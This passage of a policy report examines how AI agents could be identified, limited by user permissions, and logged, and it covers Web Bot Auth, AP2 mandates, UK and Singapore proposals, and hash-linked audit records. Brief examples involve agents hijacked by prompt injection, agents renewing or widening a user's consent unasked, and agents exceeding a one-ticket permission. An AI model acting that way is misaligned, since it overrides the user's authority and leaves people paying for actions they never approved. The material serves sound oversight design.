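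A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would, as Sabin describes it, let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. Such an order could stop every agent that relied on a company's servers, including agents that operate browsers, something no single platform can do. It would also stop many harmless agents, and it would not affect copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

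The table compares what the main measures would mandate, with the EU's agreed payments text as the open-banking benchmark.

| Measure | Identity | Scope | Records | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Yes: authorised firms must identify themselves to banks | Yes: payment accounts, within the customer's permission | Yes: banks give authorities data on access, and customers get a dashboard | Yes: customers can withdraw access, and banks can refuse on fraud grounds |
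| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Yes: providers register with the FTC, possibly by self-attestation | Yes: the user's authorisation must be limited, and the FTC may set limits by sector | Partly: agents keep records for the user, who can have them deleted | Partly: users can withdraw consent and the FTC can deregister providers, but platforms need not block them |
| Digital Markets Act | No register of agents | Partly: gatekeepers may protect their systems, but no common limits apply to agents | No agent-specific duty | No common procedure for agents |
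| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for verifying builders and operators, voluntary for most | Standards for controlling agents, voluntary for most | Standards for tamper-proof logs, voluntary for most | Standards for shutting agents down, voluntary for most |

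## Identifying an agent and the party behind it

When an AI agent requests a seat from an airline, the airline may want to know which application sent the request, which model that application uses, and whom the agent is acting for. Existing methods usually identify at most one of these, according to *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), a brief from the North American standards body Financial Data Exchange (FDX).

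Identifying an agent's application, model and user serves different purposes. An airline that receives thousands of searches a minute needs to know which application is sending them so that it can limit that application's requests. If researchers find that a particular model obeys instructions hidden in web pages, a regulator would want to find every agent that runs on that model. If an agent books a seat that nobody wanted, the airline needs to know who the user is and whether that person authorised the booking.

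### What an open-banking credential reveals

A budgeting firm might replace its nightly script for fetching customers' transactions with an AI agent that decides which accounts to query, which dates to request and how to handle errors. FDX gives a similar example and points out that the bank would notice no difference in the caller. In the UK, the bank could identify the company, app and customer from the firm's certificates and access token, but it could not tell from them that a model now makes the decisions, or which model it is.

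The bank also can't tell which copy of the agent is calling. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a copy that runs for a particular user, with its own memory, tools and history. Two instances of one product can behave very differently, for example if one has read a malicious email.

In a July webinar, FDX (2026) reported that companies disagree about whether they need a new signal showing which agent acted or who operated it. Some want one so that they can trace mistakes. Others think contracts and registration already do enough, since an agent has no legal standing and the firm answers for whatever software it runs. They are probably right about responsibility where a contract exists. But a contract doesn't help the firm or the bank find the faulty instance, and an airline usually has no contract with the provider of a visiting agent.

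An agent that logs in with its user's password is even harder to identify. FDX notes that most bot-detection systems can't tell assistants that customers have authorised from unauthorised scrapers, so a bank trying to stop fraud may block legitimate agents.

### How a signed request proves identity

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent identify itself to a website it has never dealt with before. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the latest draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. At present, websites often identify a program by the name it gives, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers.

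With Web Bot Auth, a flight search would work as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign parts of the request. These include the airline's domain name, the web address of the public key, an expiry time and a fingerprint that identifies the key.
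3. The airline's server looks up that web address, downloads the public keys listed there and picks the one with the matching fingerprint. It can store the list for later requests.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone has altered the signed parts or used a different private key.

The server must record which web address each key came from. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a key at one address, sign a request with it and name a respected company's address in the request. A server that had stored the key without its origin would attribute the request to the company, which would have no way of noticing.

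A successful check shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. The airline can then count, limit or block requests from that address. The provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the address stays the same.

The minimum signature, though, covers the airline's domain name but not the specific page or the contents of the request. Anyone who obtained a signed flight search could attach its signature to a different request to the same airline until the signature expired, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. An agent can sign more of the request, but the draft doesn't require this. The minimum may be enough for reading public pages, but an airline should insist on a fuller signature for bookings.

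Web Bot Auth is also voluntary. A provider with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. The airline can't tell whether an unsigned request comes from a person, an ordinary program or an agent that doesn't identify itself. A mandate could require agents to sign, but the airline would still need another way to spot those that didn't.

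### Linking the agent to its user

Web Bot Auth does not identify the user or show what the user has authorised. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes between impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates its user looks exactly like that user in the airline's records. With delegation, the agent proves its own identity and separately shows that the user has authorised it.

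An "on-behalf-of" access token is one way to identify both an agent and the user it acts for. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, the agent sends the authorisation server its own credential together with the user's original token. The server returns a new token that names the user in one field and the agent in another. If the user later disputes a flight booking, the airline can see that the agent made it and on whose authority.

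Otsuka and colleagues report that, in the survey that found widespread use of shared keys, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. South considers existing OAuth methods adequate within one organisation, but less adequate between organisations without a shared identity system.

A token that names the user doesn't prove that the user saw the request. In an example from FDX, a customer tells an assistant to keep a bank connection open, and a year later the assistant renews the consent without asking. The bank's records show a valid renewal in the customer's name, although only software was involved.

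Chan and colleagues propose IDs for individual instances of an agent. Each ID would contain a unique identifier, like an aircraft's tail number, and could link to a description of the system, its certificates and the person or company responsible for it. An ordinary OAuth token works at one service, so it can't show that the agent using an airline's service is the same one using a hotel's. A shared ID could, which would help an investigator trace an incident across several companies.

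Agent IDs would be especially useful for sub-agents, which an agent creates to do parts of a task. Someone could split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, but an investigator could connect them if every sub-agent's ID pointed to the agent that created it. South argues that the service at the end of a chain of agents should be able to verify every step back to the user. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that makes this possible, so a hotel that sees only the last sub-agent may have no way to trace the person who started the task.

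Identifying the model is harder than identifying the application or the user. A provider can publish a model card, a document describing how a model was trained and tested, but the card doesn't prove that the agent is running that model. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that builds a fingerprint of the model and its software version into the agent's identity, so that changing either one invalidates the identity. This would not detect a change to the agent's instructions, which can alter its behaviour without changing the model. For now, a service has to rely on the provider to say which model is acting. A law could at least require providers to keep accurate records of which model each agent uses and disclose them after an incident.

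### Identifiers for companies and NIST's first project

A company is easier to identify than its software, because it is a legal entity and changes less often. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is an international code for organisations, used widely in finance. A newer digital version, the vLEI, lets a company prove cryptographically who may act for it. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation that runs the LEI system, proposes extending the vLEI to agents.

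In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to exchange currency up to a set amount during a set period. The agent sends the payment company a chain of credentials that identifies the business and the officer and shows what the agent is authorised to do. Before acting, the payment company checks the whole chain, including whether anyone has withdrawn the authority. The proposal is still a design, and GLEIF has not settled whether each sub-agent would need its own credential. It suits companies better than a person running an agent at home. GLEIF also has an interest in wider use of its identifiers.

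The US government's work on identity also starts with companies. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask what information an agent's identity must contain, whether it should last for only one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or to an organisation. Their project would begin with agents inside businesses, where the owner controls both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't help the airline.

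The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The centre's project page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". A legislator who wants a finished American standard for identifying visiting agents will probably have to wait.

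The table compares what each method would tell a service.

| Method | Which application? | Which model? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK open-banking certificate and token | The firm and its registered app, but not the instance | No | The customer whose account it is |
| Web Bot Auth | The web address that publishes the key | No | No |
| On-behalf-of token | The agent, as the authorisation server knows it | Only if the server adds this | The user |
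| Proposed agent ID | The instance | Only if the ID links to a description | Only if the ID links to a person or company |
| GLEIF's proposed credential | The agent holding the credential | No | The company and the officer who gave authority |

### Who vouches for the identity

A signature can prove that a provider controls a web address without showing who the provider is. Someone still has to vouch for the provider's identity, and that could be the provider itself, a private certifier or a public registry.

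Self-attestation is the least burdensome option. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft to Web Bot Auth, describes a file in which an operator states its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. This lets a student or a small business take part without waiting for approval. But it could let in fraudsters just as easily, and so could self-attestation under the AI AGENT Act. South warns about a similar weakness in the Model Context Protocol's early registration method, which let software obtain credentials without any link to a real developer or company, leaving the service with many registered clients and nobody to contact about them.

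Chan and colleagues suggest certificates that state which tools an agent can use, how far it can act on its own, and how it handles sensitive information. Private certifiers could check these details as well as the agent's name. Competition between certifiers might keep prices down and let some specialize in medicine or banking.

Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe as a warning. The company certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. This is an example of adverse selection. A dubious website gains more from a certificate than a well-known honest one does, so its owner is more likely to apply, and weak checks let it pass.

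The finding concerns a voluntary scheme for websites, and it doesn't mean that certification makes a company dishonest. If the law required every agent to have a certificate, reputable providers would have to apply as well as dubious ones. But dubious providers could still choose the most lenient certifier, so a regulator would need to inspect the certifiers and publish how often the agents they approve cause trouble. The draft AI AGENT Act would need the same protection.

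A public registry applies one set of checks to everyone and gives services one place to look. It costs more to run, and a slow or biased registrar could keep good agents out. Separate registries at each service would be worse for providers, which would have to apply to each one. At the FDX webinar, Sean Estrada of the payments company Stripe warned that such registries could work badly at scale. Otsuka and colleagues report that Singapore's cybersecurity guidance requires organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents. Such a registry may suit a company's own agents but is less practical for a shop that strangers' agents visit.

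Self-attestation seems sufficient for agents that only read public pages. A public registry of providers looks best for agents that spend money or handle private accounts, with certifiers doing the more technical checks. The registry could list the web address where each provider publishes its Web Bot Auth keys. A service would check the signature on an agent's request, then look up the address in the registry to find the registered company.

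### Stolen keys and shell companies

A thief who copies a provider's private key can sign requests in the provider's name. Under Web Bot Auth, the provider can respond only by removing the matching public key from its website, and each service may keep accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its stored list. Otsuka and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which a separate "vault" holds an agent's credentials. The vault either makes the request for the agent or gives it a single-use token, so a thief who breaks into the agent can steal at most that token.

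A credential vault doesn't help if an attacker takes control of the agent through prompt injection. The agent then acts for the attacker using its genuine credentials, which the service accepts.

Verifying a company's identity may also not be enough to hold anyone responsible for its agent. A fraudster could set up a shell company, which has no real business, register an agent under its name and abandon both when services began to block the agent. A legal entity identifier would identify the company, but the company might have no money to compensate anyone. A registrar would need to find out who controls each company and stop the same people from returning under a new name. Requiring a deposit or insurance would make each new shell company more expensive, though it would also burden honest small providers.

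### Anonymity and disclosure on request

People can do many things online without giving their names, but they could lose that anonymity if their agents are identified. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. South adds the risk that people could be tracked across many services. A list of the clinics, lawyers and news sites that someone's agent has contacted would be very sensitive.

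Web Bot Auth avoids some of this by identifying the provider. Meunier and Major recommend that a key represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. But a service then can't distinguish an abusive user from the provider's other users.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the user's identity and reveal it only when someone has good reason to ask. The service dealing with the agent would know that a real person was responsible for it, but not who. Internet providers already do something similar when they give customers' details to criminal investigators. South also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an agent prove it had a certain permission without revealing its identity. However, fitting these proofs into existing identity systems and regulations remains difficult.

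An intermediary creates its own risks: a break-in could expose many people at once, and a government with weak courts might demand names too easily. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request an identity and under what conditions. A law could require a court order in most cases, notify the user afterwards, and have the intermediary give each service a different identifier so that services couldn't combine their records. Services would then need the intermediary's help to spot an agent causing trouble in several places, but this drawback seems acceptable for ordinary consumer services. An agent acting for a company has a weaker claim to anonymity and could name the company in most cases.

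### Identity does not show that an agent is safe

Verifying an agent's identity does not show that the agent is safe. An agent that has misunderstood the dates will book the wrong flight even if the airline has verified the agent, its provider and its user. Otsuka and colleagues note that current methods authenticate the "container", such as a token or certificate, rather than the model, the instructions or the intention behind the next action.

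Identifying the party behind an agent gives the airline someone to contact and hold responsible. It also lets the airline connect a request with the provider's past behaviour. That history is useful evidence of how the agent will behave, but it is no guarantee, since an update or a malicious web page can suddenly change the agent's behaviour.

GLEIF doubts that the industry will soon agree on a precise, permanent identity for software that keeps changing and often consists of parts from several companies. GLEIF suggests that it may be more practical in the meantime to establish who controls an agent and tightly restrict what the agent may do.

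## Limiting what an agent may do for a user

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy one rail ticket from London to York for at most £80, before Friday, from either of two named sellers. The agent could exceed this permission by spending £95, buying on Saturday, going to a third seller, or buying a gift card. Other companies can stop the agent only if they receive the permission in a form their software can check.

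Even this short instruction is ambiguous. "Before Friday" could refer to the purchase or the journey, and the £80 may or may not include a booking fee. A person would probably guess correctly, but software needs an exact time and total. The examples below assume that the agent must buy by midnight on Thursday and that the £80 includes fees.

### Three ways to write the permission

A plain OAuth scope is a short label, such as "buy tickets". After the user logs in, each seller would give the agent a token carrying that label. The seller could then stop the agent from changing the user's password and make the token expire at a set time, such as Thursday night. But the label does not include a price, so the seller would accept an order for £95 even if the user's limit was £80. A seller could create a label for "tickets up to £80", but it would need a separate label for every limit a user might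 choose.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let software send structured details of a permission. Nordic APIs notes that several open-finance systems already use them, including the one in the United Arab Emirates. The rail permission might look like this, with field names invented for the example:

```
action: buy_rail_ticket
route: London to York
quantity: 1
maximum_total: 80.00 GBP
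buy_before: Friday 00:00
sellers: [Seller A, Seller B]
```

Once the user approves these details, software can check each order against them. It can refuse the £95 ticket without having to work out what the user wanted.

This works only if everyone interprets the fields in the same way. Nordic APIs suggests that a request could also carry written instructions for the agent. In its example, the agent moves money out of a current account when the balance exceeds £5,000, and invests any surplus over the customer's outgoings for the next three months. If the £5,000 threshold had its own field, a bank could easily enforce it. The other instruction depends on a forecast of the customer's outgoings, and two programs could reach different figures from the same account. Nordic APIs expects a real design to put more of these instructions into structured fields.

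In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs a record called a "mandate". If the user will be away when the agent buys a ticket, the agent must first state its understanding of what to buy. The user confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, on a "trusted surface", a screen meant to obtain informed consent. The resulting Checkout Mandate lists the user's conditions and stays "open" while the agent searches. When the agent finds a suitable ticket, it "closes" the mandate. The seller signs the basket to commit itself to the sale, and a separate Payment Mandate goes to the payment companies. A user who is present throughout signs for the final basket instead, which leaves less room for misunderstanding.

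The main advantage of a mandate over a Rich Authorization Request is that the seller receives the user's own signature, which is useful evidence in a dispute. A mandate doesn't necessarily catch more breaches. One weakness is that AP2 lets the company behind the shopping agent also provide the trusted surface, so a company that earns commission on sales could design the screen on which users set their limits.

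The table shows which breaches software could detect under each method. The last two columns assume that the sellers and the user's payment company all check the details they receive.

| Breach | Plain OAuth scope | Rich Authorization Request | AP2 mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending £95 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Buying on Saturday | Only if the token has expired | Yes | Yes |
| Going to a third seller | Yes, because the token doesn't work there | Yes | Yes |
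| Buying a gift card | Only if the scope is limited to tickets | Yes | Yes |
| Buying one ticket from each seller | No | Only if the payment company counts purchases | Only if the payment company counts purchases |
| Choosing a needlessly slow train | No | No | No |

If the agent buys a £70 ticket from each seller, both sellers see an order within the limit, but the user has paid £140 for two tickets. Only the payment company can notice, because it handles both payments. However, it may not know what the agent bought, since AP2 is designed to show each company only the information it needs. A law that required sellers to check limits would therefore not expose this breach unless it also covered payment companies.

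### When the task changes

The rail permission works well because the task is small and known in advance. FDX points out that people may use one assistant to budget today, compare mortgages tomorrow and reduce their tax next quarter, and each task needs different data. In its example, a customer lets an assistant read a current account for budgeting, then asks whether they are paying too much for insurance. The assistant needs records the original permission does not cover.

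The assistant has to stop and ask again if the scope is narrow, but a scope broad enough for every future question lets it see far more than most tasks require. Ordinary apps with several uses already tend to request every scope they might need. Agents make this worse because neither the developer nor the user can list the uses in advance. FDX also warns that if the API's permissions are too rigid, agents may go back to logging in with customers' passwords.

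A separate, short-lived permission for each task seems the best compromise. The assistant could keep its access to the current account and ask for the insurance records only when the user raises a question that needs them. The user would see more prompts, but each would be easier to judge because it would concern something they had just asked for.

The other problem FDX describes is that an agent may manage the customer's consent. The assistant that renewed a bank connection without asking could also widen it. Six months after the renewal, the connected app might request access to the customer's investment accounts, and the assistant might approve the request because it seems to fit the customer's goals. Three years after the original instruction, the customer would not have been asked about either the renewal or the wider access.

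The EU's 180-day reauthorisation rule is supposed to prevent this. Nordic APIs describes such rules as deliberate friction, meant to ensure that customers know what they are agreeing to. If software can complete the renewal, the rule still creates work but no longer protects anyone. A better rule would let an agent reduce or end access on its own but require a person to approve any renewal or extension. Banks would then need a way to tell whether a person had given that approval.

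### Strong customer authentication

In many cases, UK and EU payment firms must already use strong customer authentication to check that the customer is present. The customer must provide at least two independent proofs from three categories: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), the rules require this when a user initiates an electronic payment and do not explicitly provide for a non-human doing so.

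The rules can obstruct agents that follow them while some that don't go undetected. An agent cannot provide a fingerprint, so an honest agent buying the rail ticket at 3 a.m. may have to wake the user. An agent with access to the user's password and text messages might be able to supply a PIN and a code sent to the phone, and the bank would then record that the user was present.

Freshfields suggests that the user could authenticate once and receive a token, limited in time and scope, for the agent to use as proof. For the rail ticket, the user would confirm the permission with a fingerprint on Monday, and the agent would present the token when it found a ticket on Wednesday. A real person still sets the limits, but the bank can check the agent's later purchase against them only if the token refers to structured limits like those above. Otherwise, it has to trust that the purchase falls within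 them.

The same change affects who pays for mistakes. UK payment firms generally bear the loss from an unauthorised payment. But if a user gives an agent a budget of £100 a month, it is unclear which individual payments the user has authorised. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests that regulators may ask whether the user authorised the agent to act, and then whether each payment was within the agreed limits. A £95 rail ticket would fail the second test, but a £78 ticket for the wrong train might pass both, leaving the user with the loss.

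### Proposals in the UK and Singapore

The UK has begun to change its payment rules but has not decided how they should apply to agents. In March 2026 the FCA committed to considering whether agent payments needed new regulation. Payment Expert (2026) described this as a step beyond the FCA's usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology.

The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026) asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. The government has also committed to start revoking the legislation on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes instead. The existing technical standards reduced fraud but made payments more cumbersome, so the FCA will have to make payments easier without letting fraud rise again.

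The government also wants a new right of access for variable recurring payments, and this part of the consultation may matter more for mandated interfaces. A customer approves these payments as a series, and their amounts can change. A bank might have to accept a mandate for the whole series if an authorised payment firm requests it. A shopping agent needs roughly this kind of authority. A firm could obtain the customer's approval for a monthly budget and let its agent spend within it. The government is still considering how widely the right should apply.

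In October, the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In November, it published expectations for firms, summarised in Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities accepting them could create. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology providers.

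These expectations are a good start, but they let each bank decide how to learn an agent's limits. If every bank chose a different format, a small agent provider would face costs similar to those outside firms faced with the EU's varied open-banking interfaces.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has gone further on the technical design. In July 2026 it published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR, developed with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes SAFR's four parts: an identity layer, a store of the rules that apply to each agent, an engine that checks every proposed action against those rules, and a log of the decisions. The engine can let an action proceed, let it proceed but flag it for review, pause it until a person approves, or deny it.

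For the rail ticket, a bank might allow a £72 purchase from a named seller and flag a £79 purchase that followed several failed attempts. It might pause an £84 purchase in case the user would accept the higher price, and block a gift card purchase. Having these four responses is more useful than a yes or no, because many breaches are small and the user may be willing to approve them.

However, Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that SAFR checks actions against limits that financial institutions set. A user's £80 limit would have to be added to the bank's store of rules before the engine could enforce it. SAFR is also voluntary. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.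 Pilots and sandbox tests were due to follow its publication, so evidence that the design works with real customers is still needed.

### Approving every action or setting limits

Asking the user to approve every action gives the most control when there are few actions. A user who reviews a train booking before the agent pays can reject a slow train, which a spending limit wouldn't catch. But an agent that has to wait for approval can't buy a cheap ticket that appears while the user is asleep. Over a long task, the user may also start approving prompts without reading them, a problem FDX calls consent fatigue. In remarks quoted by Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic.

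Spending limits restrict the damage without needing anyone's attention. If a bank enforces a budget of £100 a month, even an agent that obeys a criminal's hidden instructions can spend no more than that. An unnoticed fault could still cost the user £1,200 over a year, but no more than £300 if the permission expired after three months. Freshfields describes a simple spending limit, a wallet that the user fills in advance and the agent can spend from freely.

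A spending limit is little help when an agent only reads data. FDX gives the example of an agent that should check an account once a day but starts downloading the full transaction history every five minutes. That is 288 requests a day, all within the agent's scope. A service would need limits on the frequency and volume of requests, and software that detects sudden changes in behaviour. Such software has to be tuned for agents, because existing fraud systems often treat many payments within seconds as a sign of a stolen account, and an agent working as intended may also pay that quickly.

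Limits and expiry dates seem the better default, with a person approving only the steps that are hard to reverse or that change the permission itself. These might include a first payment to a new recipient, a large non-refundable purchase, or access to another account. AP2 allows such checks. A seller that is unsure it can meet a request can ask the user to return and confirm the purchase, and the bank and others involved in the payment can demand a further check.

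A mandate would have to limit a service's power to demand extra checks, because the service could use them to make rival agents tiresome to use. A shop might demand a fingerprint for every purchase by an outside agent but none for purchases by its own. Lawmakers could prevent this by listing the actions that justify an extra check and applying the same list to the service's own agent.

### Permitted purchases that serve the user badly

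The agent might find a direct train for £35 and a slower one for £78, and buy the slower one. The purchase is within the price limit, on time and from a named seller, so no automatic check would stop it. The agent may have misunderstood the timetable, or its provider may earn a commission from that seller. The seller could also have written its listing to manipulate the agent, a kind of fraud that Pinsent Masons expects regulators will have to address.

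A spending limit can raise the price. A seller that can read the £80 maximum before making an offer has a reason to charge £79. The agent could avoid this by getting a signed price before revealing the limit, or the payment company could check the maximum without showing it to the seller.

The user could add more conditions, such as a direct train and a refundable ticket. This helps with preferences that the user can state in advance, and software can check them if they are precise. In one of AP2's examples, the user wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and close to the main stage. A program can check the price, but it can't check "close" unless someone has specified which rows count. Each added condition also makes it more likely that the agent will find nothing to buy.

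Some of this harm is easier to correct after the purchase. Pinsent Masons suggests that new rules could include cooling-off periods and a right to reverse what an agent has done. The user could then return the £78 ticket without proving that the agent had broken a limit. Sellers would bear the cost, though, and might raise prices to cover it.

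## Recording agent actions for users, services and supervisors

Anyone who wants to reverse an agent's purchase or find out what went wrong needs a record of what the agent did. Open-finance interfaces already generate billions of request records. Supervisors mainly use them to check that the system works and that banks treat rivals fairly, but an overseer of agents would need more than that.

### What open-finance supervisors collect

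Dias and colleagues distinguish between monitoring the whole system and supervising individual firms, and they recommend putting system-wide monitoring first because it shows supervisors which firms to inspect. A supervisor monitoring the system might notice, for example, that one bank rejects far more requests from a particular rival than from anyone else. Supervising a firm means examining its conduct and controls, for example through an inspection. Firms that only read account data tend to get little individual attention, and many small agent providers would probably be in the same position.

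The core data are numerical and include how often each interface is available, how quickly it responds, how many requests it rejects, how many customers have active consents, and how long firms take to settle disputes. Supervisors may also collect customer complaints, reports of fraud and cyberattacks, the prices firms charge each other, and surveys of what firms do with the data. Dias and colleagues consider monthly or quarterly figures too slow for spotting faults and misconduct, and would ideally have supervisors see them in near real time.

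Brazil comes nearest to this. Its implementation body, Open Finance Brasil, processed records of about 10 billion requests a week in January 2026. At that rate, Brazil's system handles as many requests in two and a half weeks as the UK's nine largest banks answered successfully in all of 2025. The records are metadata, which describe each request but not the customer's transactions. About half of the body's staff of just over 100 work on monitoring. They score each participant from 1 to 10, based on some 15 compliance measures and other operational criteria, and handle around 9,000 reports of errors and disputes a month. The central bank has its own monitoring team, which often phones a firm about a fault before considering a penalty.

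Until mid-2024, Open Finance Brasil collected spreadsheets from each participant and could do only basic checks. A country that mandated interfaces for agents could therefore start simply too, but it would soon need better tools if agents became popular.

The UK relies more on supervising individual firms. The FCA has an open-banking team, but no team that systematically watches the whole system. Its payments supervisors examine firms according to risk, and each firm reports less often than in Brazil, submitting fraud figures, for instance, twice a year. Open Banking's published totals show overall traffic, and an FCA report has suggested more automated, real-time reporting. Australia mixes the two approaches, collecting daily performance figures automatically and fuller reports twice a year.

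Even with Brazil's data, a supervisor could answer only some questions about agents. The supervisor could see that a firm's requests had tripled overnight, but would need more detail in each log entry to see why.

### A log entry and a double purchase

Suppose the agent with permission to buy one ticket to York for up to £80 has bought a £70 ticket from each seller. The sellers' logs contain these entries:

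| Field | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Sub-agent 1 | Sub-agent 2 |
| Provider | Example Travel Ltd | Example Travel Ltd |
| User reference | A-5520 | B-8817 |
| Permission relied on | P-204: one ticket, up to £80 | P-204: one ticket, up to £80 |
| Request | Buy one ticket, London to York, £70 | Buy one ticket, London to York, £70 |
| Result | Sold | Sold |
| Time | Order 09:14:02, confirmation 09:14:05 | Order 09:14:04, confirmation 09:14:07 |
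| Parent agent | Trip agent 31 | Trip agent 31 |

An investigator can see from this that both orders relied on a permission for one ticket, so the second went beyond what the user had allowed. The orders share a parent agent, which indicates that they came from one task and makes a thief or a repeated instruction from the user less likely. Seller B received its order before Seller A had confirmed the first, so the second sub-agent was probably not retrying a failed purchase. Most likely, the parent agent told both sub-agents to buy a ticket when it should have told them to compare prices, which points to a fault at the provider.

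If the records omitted the parent agent and permission, the investigator would have two ordinary purchases with different customer numbers. The times must also be accurate, because a clock three seconds off at either seller could reverse the recorded order of events.

The request field must describe the purchase fully. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned. The log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct the action from it. An IETF draft standard for agent identity lists seven minimum items for an audit record, including the agent, the party it acts for, the action requested and the time. It has no separate item for the result or the parent agent. As Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, it also doesn't require the details that determine an action's effect, such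 as the recipient of an email.

The permission field should refer to a record that the agent did not write. In an invented example from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email to a journalist, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for it. The firm's policy required the user to approve the specific recipient and attachment, but the click shows only that something happened in the agent's own interface under the user's account.

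Separate fields also make logs much easier to search. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, planted failures in artificial logs and tried to find the relevant safety checks. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. Real investigations will be messier, but the advantage will probably remain.

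The user should also be able to read the record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers build screens where users can inspect what the agents have done for them. In the York case, the user would also need the sellers' entries, in case the provider's screen showed only one purchase.

### Reasons, other services and onward sharing

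The sellers' logs do not record why the parent agent let both sub-agents buy. The Singapore Consensus would have developers record an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their records because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and model providers may forbid customers to log it.

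As a reasonable compromise, the provider could keep the reasoning for a short time and disclose it only in an investigation. Even unreliable reasoning could help an engineer find the fault behind the double purchase, but the sellers do not need to see it.

Each seller also sees only its own part of a task. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records consistent across organisations. This makes sense technically, because that party knows which sub-agents it created. But in the York case that party is the provider whose mistake the investigator is examining, so the investigator needs to check its account against the sellers' logs.

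Data can also travel further than the interface's log shows. FDX calls this the "third-hop problem". In its example, a financial app's agent fetches a customer's transactions from a bank and sends them to an outside company's language model to sort into categories. That company is not a registered recipient under the app's agreement with the bank, so the bank's rules may not bind it.

FDX suggests a better design in which the app queries the model about the meaning of a merchant code without sending the customer's transactions. The app could also run the model on the customer's device or the app's own servers. A mandate could encourage these designs by requiring agent providers to record each outside company that receives customer data, what kind of data it received, and why. Because a provider could still leave a company off the list, an inspector would have to compare the list with the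 provider's contracts and network traffic. This is slow, which is another reason to prefer designs that share less data.

### Linked and signed records

A provider that has caused a loss may want to alter its log. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a system that would expose such changes. A proxy program sits between the agent and the MCP servers it uses. The proxy checks each request against a permission signed by the user or employer, then allows the request, refuses it or asks a person. It records each decision and the reasons for it.

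Mandato links these records with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash. For the third record, the formula is:

```
h3 = H(h2 + r3)
```

Here r3 is the third record, h2 is the second record's hash, the plus sign joins the two, and H is the hash function. If someone later changes the second record, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute h3. The provider could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, so Mandato regularly has an outside service timestamp a summary of the log. The provider can't change that summary afterwards.

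The log can also hold hashes in place of sensitive details, such as a passenger's name. An investigator who later receives the name can check it against the hash. The hash should also include a secret random number, because otherwise anyone with a list of likely names could find the right one by testing each.

Mandato is still under construction, so Racioppi reports targets rather than measurements. One is that the proxy should add no more than 5% of a typical tool's running time for 95% of the requests it lets straight through. Another is that every request should have a record, even after a crash.

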